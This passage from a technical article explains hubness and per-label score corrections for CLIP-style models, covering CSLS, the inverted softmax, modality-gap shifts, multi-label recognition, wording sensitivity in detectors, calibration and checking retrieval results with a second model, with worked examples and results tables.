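$$\frac{e^{\beta s(x,l)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s(x_j,l)}}$$

A hub scores high on many reference images, so its denominator is large. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\beta$ shows that the normalisation subtracts $\frac1\beta\log\sum_j e^{\beta s(x_j,l)}$ from the label's score. This term is close to the label's highest reference score when $\beta$ is large, and to the average of all its reference scores, plus a constant that is the same for every label, when $\beta$ is small. Raising $\beta$ therefore has much the same effect as lowering $k$. In English-to-Italian translation, the inverted softmax raised the share of words translated correctly from 36.9% to 41.7%.

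In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) describe CSLS and the inverted softmax as versions of one method, which uses a bank of sample queries to identify the candidates that are hubs. They add a dynamic inverted softmax, which corrects an image's scores only if its top label before correction was also the top label for at least one image in the bank.

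### Husky or wolf?

In this invented example, a photograph of a wolf scores 0.30 for "husky" and 0.29 for "wolf", so CLIP chooses the wrong label. These are the two labels' scores on five reference images:

| Reference image | "husky" | "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| a husky | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| a wolf | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| a fox | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| a street | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| a bowl of fruit | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Average of all five | 0.226 | 0.222 |
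| Average of the top two | 0.320 | 0.280 |

The corrections then give the photograph these scores:

| Correction | "husky" | "wolf" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.290 | husky |
| Subtract the average of all five | 0.074 | 0.068 | husky |
| Z-score | 0.76 | 1.07 | wolf |
| Subtract 0.75 × the top-two average | 0.060 | 0.080 | wolf |
| CSLS with $k=2$ | −0.015 | 0.005 | wolf |
| Inverted softmax with $\beta=100$ | 0.04 | 0.84 | wolf |

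All of these corrections still give the reference husky the right label.

"Husky" scores too high on animals that look like dogs, but "wolf" scores higher on the street and the fruit. These differences nearly cancel in the average of all five images, so subtracting that average doesn't help. The street and fruit scores are irrelevant to the choice between "husky" and "wolf", because a classifier with suitable labels for those images would never assign either animal to them. A label's highest reference scores come from images for which it is a serious candidate, and a hub takes images from other labels among these. With a weight of 0.75, "wolf" wins for any $k$ from 1 to 4 and loses at $k=5$.

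The retrieval results support this. Distribution normalisation, an earlier method, subtracts the mean reference embedding from each embedding, which amounts to subtracting each candidate's average score. Chowdhury and colleagues tested both methods on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with five captions each. CLIP found a correct caption for 50.0% of photographs, both on its own and with distribution normalisation. Subtracting the top-$k$ mean raised this to 53.7%. Part of the difference may come from tuning, because Chowdhury and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $k$ separately for each model and dataset.

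### Why the weight is usually below 1

If a label scores 0.04 too high on every image, its top-$k$ mean is also 0.04 too high. Subtracting $\lambda$ times that mean therefore removes a fraction $\lambda$ of the offset. CSLS removes half of it, and a weight of 0.75 removes three quarters. The z-score and the inverted softmax remove all of it.

A weight of 1 would be best if the highest reference scores measured only the offset, but some of those scores come from images that show the label. Suppose the wolf in the reference set above were replaced by a second husky with the same scores as the first. The top-two averages would be 0.33 for "husky" and 0.27 for "wolf". With a weight of 1, a new husky with those scores would get 0 for both labels, so the scores would no longer separate the two. With a weight of 0.75, "husky" would still win, but its lead would shrink from 0.06 to 0.015.

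This probably explains the weights that worked best for Chowdhury and colleagues. The best weight was usually 0.75 with reference data from the same dataset and between 0.25 and 0.5 with reference data from another dataset, where a smaller $k$ of about 8 to 16 also worked better.

The mean of the top $k$ changes slowly as $k$ grows, so the exact choice matters little when the reference data suit the task. With a weight of 0.75, CLIP's accuracy at finding captions on COCO was 50.0% for $k=1$, 52.1% for $k=4$, 53.0% for $k=16$ and 54.2% for $k=128$. A single reference score is riskier. For a CLIP model already fine-tuned on COCO, $k=1$ lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 60.7%, while $k=64$ raised it to 65.4%.

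Choosing $k$ is harder for class labels than for captions. Each caption describes one photograph, so probably few reference images match it exactly. VIRO's reference set, however, has 5 matching crops for "toaster" and 590 for "dog". Suppose true matches score 0.27 for either label and the best of the other crops score 0.19. With $k=128$, the mean is about 0.19 for "toaster" and 0.27 for "dog". A weight of 0.75 then lowers "dog" by 0.058 more than "toaster", although neither label had an offset beforehand. Setting $k$ to 5 avoids this but bases each label's penalty on only five images. If no reference image shows a label, its penalty is too small because its top scores come only from near misses.

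### Reference data that miss the hubs

Bogolin and colleagues tested what happens when the bank doesn't suit the task. A model had to find the right video for a description in MSR-VTT, a set of captioned videos. Each bank held 5,000 descriptions, and the table shows how often the top result was correct:

| Source of the bank | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
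| No bank (uncorrected) | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Same dataset | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
| Similar videos | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Descriptions of films | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| Same dataset, chosen to match as few videos as possible | 14.4% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

The film descriptions matched only a small subset of the videos, so they could not expose hubs among the rest. CSLS and the inverted softmax penalised the few videos that did match. Similarly, normalising a list of bird and vehicle names with only bird photographs would heavily penalise the bird names and barely penalise a hub among the vehicles. The dynamic version avoided harm by leaving most scores unchanged. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) also reports much lower accuracy with a bank from another dataset.

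The size of the reference set seems to matter less than its content. Chowdhury and colleagues tested CLIP on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. It found the right image 64.9% of the time with all the training captions as the reference set, and 64.8% of the time with a tenth of them.

### Gains in retrieval

The corrections do reduce hubs. In the COCO test, each photograph has five correct captions, but CLIP returned one photograph as the best match for 162 captions. After Nearest Neighbor Normalization, the highest count was 48. These are the effects on accuracy, in per cent:

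| Model and dataset | Task | Uncorrected | Reference data from the same dataset | Reference data from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | find the image | 30.4 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| CLIP, COCO | find the caption | 50.0 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | find the image | 58.8 | 64.6 | 63.7 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | find the caption | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.1 |
| SigLIP, COCO | find the image | 47.2 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
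| SigLIP, COCO | find the caption | 65.3 | 69.9 | 66.8 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO, COCO | find the image | 45.9 | 47.4 | 46.1 |

Finding a caption for an image is the task closest to classification. Normalisation improves CLIP's accuracy at this task only about a third to a half as much as its accuracy at finding images. On Flickr30k, the gain in finding captions is 1.9 points, or 19 of 1,000 photographs. On COCO, normalisation improves CLIP's accuracy at finding images almost half as much as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuned models gain less from normalisation, and a few become slightly less accurate. For example, a BEiT-3 model fine-tuned on Flickr30k fell from 96.3% to 95.6% at finding captions.

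A method from *Balance Act* (2023) uses a bank of candidates as well as the bank of queries. It scored 37.8% on COCO image retrieval, compared with 37.5% for Nearest Neighbor Normalization, but Chowdhury and colleagues found that tuning it took 100 times as much computation.

These results concern rankings. When a program accepts or rejects labels with a single cut-off, a weight of 0.75 leaves a quarter of any offset in place, so a label that scored 0.07 too high would still score 0.0175 too high.

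### How closing the modality gap creates hubs

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap. Several methods try to improve CLIP by narrowing this gap. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* that this can change some labels' scores more than others' and so create new hubs. They call this prediction-level hubness because they count a label's final predictions, not its neighbours in the embedding space.

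The simplest correction computes the gap $g$, which is the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. It then moves every image embedding by $-\gamma g$ and every text embedding by $+\gamma g$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Before the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the new score is

$$(x-\gamma g)\cdot(t_l+\gamma g)=x\cdot t_l+\gamma\,x\cdot g-\gamma\,g\cdot t_l-\gamma^2\|g\|^2$$

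For a given image, the only added term that depends on the label is $-\gamma\,g\cdot t_l$. The correction therefore gives each label an offset of $\gamma b_l$, where $b_l=-g\cdot t_l$. Expanding $g$ gives

$$b_l=t_l\cdot\bar t-t_l\cdot\bar x$$

where $\bar t$ and $\bar x$ are the average text and image embeddings. The last term subtracts the label's average score over the images, which is a familiar offset correction. The other term favours labels whose text embeddings lie close to the average label, and so favours central labels.

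Sato and colleagues tested this on 10 classification datasets with a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32). At $\gamma=0.5$, accuracy was 15.1 points lower on average than without the shift. They then checked whether $b_l$ predicted which labels had become hubs, using rank correlations within each dataset:

| Quantity for each label at $\gamma=0.5$ | Mean correlation with $b_l$ | Range over the datasets |
|---|---|---|
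| Number of predictions | 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.89 |
| Increase in predictions | 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Images that CLIP had labelled correctly and now gives this label | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.84 |

Some correlation is unavoidable, because $b_l$ is part of the new score. Sato and colleagues found stronger evidence through an intervention, subtracting $\gamma b_l$ from each label's score. This made predictions less concentrated on a few labels and recovered part of the lost accuracy on most datasets. At the strengths that gave the lowest accuracy, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong across the 10 datasets. On average, five labels per dataset received 67% of those errors.

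Small shifts often raised accuracy, possibly because they cancelled part of an offset that CLIP already had. A larger model didn't remove the problem: ViT-L/14 lost 10.5 points on average at $\gamma=0.5$ and 22.0 points on ImageNet. CLIPRefine, which narrows the gap by further training, kept or improved accuracy without concentrating predictions in the same way. The experiment identifies the cause of the hubs that the shift creates, but doesn't show that the hubs in unmodified CLIP have the same origin.

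Sato and colleagues also replaced the cosine score with CSLS, using $k=10$. The average loss at $\gamma=0.5$ fell from 15.1 to 7.4 points. This drop of roughly half is consistent with CSLS removing half of a constant offset, although accuracy need not fall in proportion to the offset. A weight closer to 1 might recover more, but they did not test one.

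## Errors that a per-label correction cannot fix

A per-label correction applies the same adjustment to a label's scores on every image. It can fix comparisons between labels and decisions at a threshold, but it can't help when an image without a cup scores higher for "cup" than an image with one.

### What an offset leaves unchanged

For any two images $x$ and $y$, subtracting the offset $o_l$ from the scores of label $l$ keeps their order:

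$$s(x,l)-o_l > s(y,l)-o_l \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s(x,l)>s(y,l)$$

A per-label threshold only sets how far down the label's ranked list of images the classifier accepts, so it cannot correct the order of that list. Z-scores have the same limit, because subtracting a label's mean and dividing by its positive standard deviation also preserve the order.

Suppose two images that contain a cup get scores of 0.21 and 0.16 for "cup", and two images without a cup get 0.18 and 0.14. A cut-off that accepts both cup images also accepts the image at 0.18, and a cut-off strict enough to reject that image also rejects the cup image at 0.16.

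Two common measures depend only on this order, so no offset or threshold for "cup" changes them. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each image that shows the label, where precision is the share of images ranked there or higher that show the label. In the example it is $(1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random image with the label scores higher than a random image without it. In the example the image with the cup scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

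| Measure | Can a per-label offset change it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy when the program picks one label per image | yes |
| Precision, recall and F1 at one fixed cut-off | yes |
| Pooled average precision, from one ranked list of all image-label pairs | yes |
| Average precision of one label, and its mean over labels | no |
| AUC of one label | no |
| Best F1 that a label can reach with its own cut-off | no |

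In the earlier invented example of "person" and "spinning wheel", each label's average precision is 1 because its scores perfectly separate images that contain the object from images that don't. Average precision pooled across both labels is 0.82, because "person" scores higher on images without people than "spinning wheel" does on images with one. Subtracting each label's offset from its scores raises the pooled figure to 1.

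Mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure for object detectors, doesn't in principle penalize scores that are badly mismatched across labels. In practice it isn't fully independent of offsets, because the usual evaluation on LVIS, a set with over 1,000 object categories, keeps only the 300 highest-scoring boxes per image, so the categories compete for places. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) showed that a simple re-ranking of boxes could exploit this cap to raise mAP by a large margin. The paper proposed removing the competition from the per-category measure and reporting pooled average precision beside it. Calibrating the detectors' scores raised the best pooled result by 1.7 points.

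Another exception arises when images are ranked by softmax share, because the offsets of other labels can change the order. A label's own offset can't, because it multiplies the label's odds by the same factor on every image. Suppose two photographs both score 0.20 for "cup". In the first, "table" also scores 0.20 and "person" scores 0.10. In the second, "table" scores 0.10 and "person" scores 0.205. At a logit scale of 100, the share of "cup" is 50% in the first photograph and 38% in the second. Subtracting 0.02 from "person" leaves the first at 50% and raises the second to 82%, so the second now ranks higher. A study that ranks images by softmax share may therefore report a small change in mAP after a per-label correction.

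### Photographs with several objects

CLIP is worse at identifying everything in a photograph than its accuracy at naming one thing would suggest. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured an mAP of 36.9% for CLIP on the 80 labels of COCO, although they had expected 65.8% based on how often its top label was right. An ordinary network that they fine-tuned on labelled images reached 78.5%. They attribute CLIP's shortfall to its training, which matches each image with one caption and so teaches the model to focus on the most prominent object.

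Part of the shortfall may come from the softmax. Suppose a photograph of a dog beside a cup scores 0.27 for "dog" and 0.22 for "cup", while a photograph of an empty table scores 0.19 for "cup" and 0.18 for the next label. The softmax gives "cup" 0.7% in the first photograph and 73% in the second, so the empty table ranks far above the photograph that contains a cup. Raw similarity ranks the two correctly, but it has its own weakness because some images score higher than others for every text.

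The size of the shortfall also depends on the model. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* gives baselines of 47.5% and 54.4% on COCO for two CLIP models.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage scores each whole image and random crops of it. A label's final score is either its whole-image score or its best crop score minus a fixed amount, whichever is higher. A small cup fills more of a crop than of the full photograph, so its score may rise. The deduction matters because more crops also give an absent label more chances of a high score by luck. The second stage blends images and their estimated labels into new training examples with several objects, and trains a small model on them. On four datasets, this method beat earlier methods that use no labels.

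**Labels that occur together.** A fork is more likely in a photograph that also shows a knife. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* uses this to correct the other labels once CLIP is fairly sure of one. If the top label $a$ has a softmax share above 50%, the method replaces the scaled score of every other label $l$ by

$$\alpha\, s(x,l) + \log\frac{P(l\mid a)}{P(l)}$$

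where $P(l\mid a)$ is the probability of $l$ in images that show $a$. If forks appear in 5% of all images and 40% of those with a knife, "fork" gains $\log 8 \approx 2.1$, or 0.021 in cosine similarity. The correction depends on each image's top label, so it can change the order of images for "fork", which an offset can't.

The method estimates both probabilities from the softmax outputs of the images processed so far. It needs no labelled data or extra training, but its co-occurrence estimates depend on CLIP's own predictions. Because softmax scores sum to one, two objects in the same photograph lower each other's scores, so the estimates probably understate how often they appear together.

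Over five test sets, the correction raised mAP from 57.3% to 69.2% with a small CLIP model and from 62.6% to 71.8% with a larger one, but it can do harm when CLIP's top label is wrong. On the two versions of VOC, a dataset with only 20 labels, images with a confident but wrong top label lost 3.5 to 3.8 points. The wrong label there tends to come from a different kind of scene, such as an aeroplane in place of a table. On COCO, where CLIP might mistake an oven for a refrigerator, the kitchen context still helped, and such images gained 1.1 to 1.5 points.

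The paper also breaks CLIP's results down by how common each label is in the test images. On one version of COCO, plain CLIP's mAP was 42.5% for the most common third of labels and 57.9% for the rarest third. Common labels scored lower even though a random ranking would favor them, since its average precision is close to the label's share of the images. COCO's common labels include chairs and cups, which are often small or in the background. Frequency in COCO isn't the same as frequency in CLIP's training data, but the result shows that a common everyday label can be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to its threshold.

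### When the text points the wrong way

A label's text embedding defines a direction, and CLIP scores an image by how far its embedding lies along that direction. If the direction is wrong, moving the cut-off doesn't help. Thiagarajan (2026), in *Shared Subspace Correction for Multi-Label Classification with Vision-Language Encoders*, studied scores that compare a positive prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", with a negative one, such as "a photo without a dog". The direction $v_l$ for label $l$ runs from the negative embedding to the positive one. Changing it by $d_l$ gives

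$$x\cdot(v_l+d_l)=x\cdot v_l+x\cdot d_l$$

The last term differs from image to image, so the change can reorder the images.

To find better directions, Thiagarajan first trained a separate classifier for each label on labelled images and compared its direction with the text's. The differences were large, and similar across labels. On chest X-rays with 14 labels, five shared directions captured nearly all the improvement. The correction method therefore learns the shared directions for all labels at once:

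1. Draw a direction in the embedding space.
2. Try random amounts of it on every label, and measure mAP on the labelled images each time.
3. Move each label's amount towards the values that did well, and add the result to the correction.
4. Repeat for several hundred rounds, then fine-tune the amounts.

These are the mAPs with a SigLIP model, in per cent. TagCLIP is an existing method that scores patches of the image. It uses no labelled data and does not change the text embeddings.

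| Images | Prompts only | TagCLIP | Separate classifier per label | Shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.5 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| Satellite images | 28.8 | 80.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 71.2 | 75.8 | 81.2 | 83.1 |

Wrong text directions cannot explain most of the shortfall in the satellite row, because TagCLIP reached 80.8% with the original text embeddings. Scoring the whole image at once could be one cause, and the negative prompts could be another, since CLIP-style models handle negation badly. The 10-point gain from TagCLIP to the shared correction is a better guide to how much the wrong directions lower performance, though it also includes the benefit of having labelled images.

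On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.476, slightly worse than guessing, despite the 71.2% result. A random ranking would produce this combination if roughly 70% of the images counted as positive for a typical label. No set of thresholds could make the classifier's scores useful. The correction raised the AUC to 0.675, which is still modest.

The method needs labelled images for at least some labels. On COCO, it outperformed methods that use no labelled images only once it had 5% to 10% of the calibration data. Part of the correction carries over to labels that have no labelled images. Thiagarajan divided findings from radiology reports into eight groups, learned the correction on seven and applied it to the eighth. The AUC on the unseen group averaged 0.69, against 0.60 without a correction and 0.80 with labels for that group.

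### A different name for the same object

A per-label threshold applies to one particular wording of a label. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested detectors that accept any phrase, using several names for each of 30 kinds of object. In one photograph, the detector OWL-ViT drew the same box for "person" and "human" but scored it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human", so a cut-off of 0.10 kept the "person" detection and dropped the "human" one.

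Wording can also change whether a model detects an object that isn't there. In a test of OWL-ViT on 100 COCO photographs, Thakur and Singhal searched only for absent kinds of object and counted any box that scored at least 0.10 as a false detection. This happened in 649 of 17,947 searches (3.6%). In 176 of the 2,799 combinations of a photograph and an absent kind of object (6.3%), the result depended on which name they used. The test covered one detector and one cut-off, so the rates may not apply to other detectors or cut-offs.

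Calibrating a threshold for each phrase, as VIRO does, would address the "human" example. It can't address the larger effect, the measured gaps in average precision between the best and worst wording for each kind of object. Changing the threshold doesn't change average precision, so these gaps come from changes in how the detector ranks its boxes.

| Detector | COCO: best to worst wording | COCO: two random wordings | LVIS: best to worst wording | LVIS: two random wordings |
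|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 23.4 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 16.8 |
| OWL-ViT | 19.8 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 7.1 |
| OWLv2 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The gaps are in points of average precision. The gap between two random wordings is a better estimate of the difference someone would see by typing one ordinary phrase instead of another, because the gap between the best and worst wordings grows with the number of phrases tried. Grounding DINO, the detector in VIRO, was the most sensitive, with a gap of 38.4 points between its best and worst wordings for "person" on COCO.

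CLIP's standard template can also make detection worse. On LVIS, putting the class name into "a photo of a" raised OWL-ViT's average precision from 39.5% to 43.9% but lowered Grounding DINO's from 62.3% to 35.5%. Combining the boxes from several wordings helped the unstable detectors by 3 to 5 points but lowered OWLv2 by 2.4 points on LVIS. It also requires running the detector once per wording.

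### How well one temperature works

A per-label offset can change the order of labels within an image, but not the order of images within a label. A temperature changes only the stated confidence and leaves the labels within each image in the same order.

Plain CLIP's confidence is often close to right. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an average calibration error of 4.3% over 11 datasets, from 2.0% on ImageNet to 8.2% on textures. Other CLIP models can be much worse. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) covers 84 zero-shot models and found that those trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were less well calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. After one temperature per model was fitted on half of ImageNet's validation images, the zero-shot models were better calibrated than the other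 types, and the improvement carried over to altered versions of ImageNet such as sketches.

These tests always include the right answer among the candidate labels, so they don't measure how confident CLIP is when no label fits.

Fine-tuning makes a single temperature less reliable. Tu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy and calibration error together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, looked at what happens when a prompt tuned on some classes, with a method such as CoOp, is then applied to new classes as well. The tuned models were usually too cautious about the classes they had been tuned on and too confident about new ones. The first problem calls for a temperature below 1 and the second for one above 1. These are the average calibration errors over 11 datasets with CoOp:

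| Temperature | Tuned classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95% | 13.84% |
| Fitted on tuned classes | 2.57% | 12.95% |
| Fitted on new classes | 13.05% | 7.56% |
| Chosen by text distance | 2.95% | 7.00% |

The last row is their own method, which needs no images of the new classes. It measures how far tuning has pushed a new class's text embedding away from those of the tuned classes, and lowers confidence more for classes that moved further. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) found the same two opposite errors and traced them to the gap between the top two labels' scores, which tuning shrinks for tuned classes and widens for new ones. They add two terms to the training loss. The first keeps these gaps large and even, and the second keeps the mean and spread of the text embeddings close to the original CLIP's.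 The first term alone could make the error on new classes worse, because it also widens the gap when the top label is wrong.

Methods that adapt CLIP to unlabelled images as they arrive also worsen its calibration. Jiang and colleagues tested five of them. Average accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 64.0% to between 65.4% and 70.9%, but calibration error rose from 4.3% to between 7.5% and 24.3%. Much of the added error comes from higher confidence in unchanged answers. On a set of difficult photographs, four of the methods kept CLIP's original label for 61% to 90% of the images, and their confidence on those images rose by 9 to 30 points.

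A single fitted temperature reduced the five calibration errors to between 4.2% and 12.8%. Choosing a temperature for each image, just high enough to restore CLIP's original uncertainty, reduced them to between 3.8% and 7.4%. The per-image method works only if the original uncertainty was about right. Plain CLIP is underconfident on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. One adaptation method had cut the calibration error there from 5.1% to 1.7%, and restoring the original uncertainty raised it to 5.4%.

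### Checking with a second model

If CLIP's scores don't show whether an object is present, another model's output might. VIRO uses CLIP to check a detector's boxes. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) does the reverse, using SAM 3 to check photographs that CLIP selects. A robot stores photographs as it moves around a home, and when someone asks for an object, CLIP finds the five most similar ones. SAM 3 outlines everything in a photograph that matches a phrase, and a separate component of the model first estimates whether the object is there at all. If SAM 3 finds nothing in the five photographs, the robot reports that the object is absent.

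Paul and colleagues tested this on recordings of eight apartments with 100 requests each, 30% of them for absent objects:

| System | True negative rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's best match, no check | 0% | 81.2% |
| CLIP, then a language model reading captions | 8.7% | 76.8% |
| CLIP, then SAM 3 | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| CLIP, then a language model with captions and SAM 3's scores | 78.6% | 73.9% |
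| SAM 3 on every photograph | 67.6% | 72.5% |

SAM 3 rejected most of the absent objects. CLIP alone rejected 0% because the baseline was designed to always return its best match. Paul and colleagues didn't try a threshold on CLIP's score, fixed or per label, so the test can't show how much of the gain required a second model.

A threshold would have to be strict here. If it passes 10% of photographs without the object, the chance that at least one of five unrelated photographs passes is 41%. Keeping that chance at 10% would require a threshold that passes only about 2% of photographs without the object. Running SAM 3 on every photograph rejected fewer absent objects than running it on five, probably because each additional photograph is another chance for a false detection. Running it on 1,000 photographs also takes about five minutes, compared with less than two seconds with retrieval first.

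SAM 3's check also rejected some objects that were in the photographs. It did worst on descriptive requests such as "backpack by the couch", for which the true positive rate after CLIP retrieval was 19 points lower than for plain names. Giving a language model SAM 3's scores and captions of the photographs recovered most of the wrongly rejected objects and lowered the true negative rate by less than 5 points.
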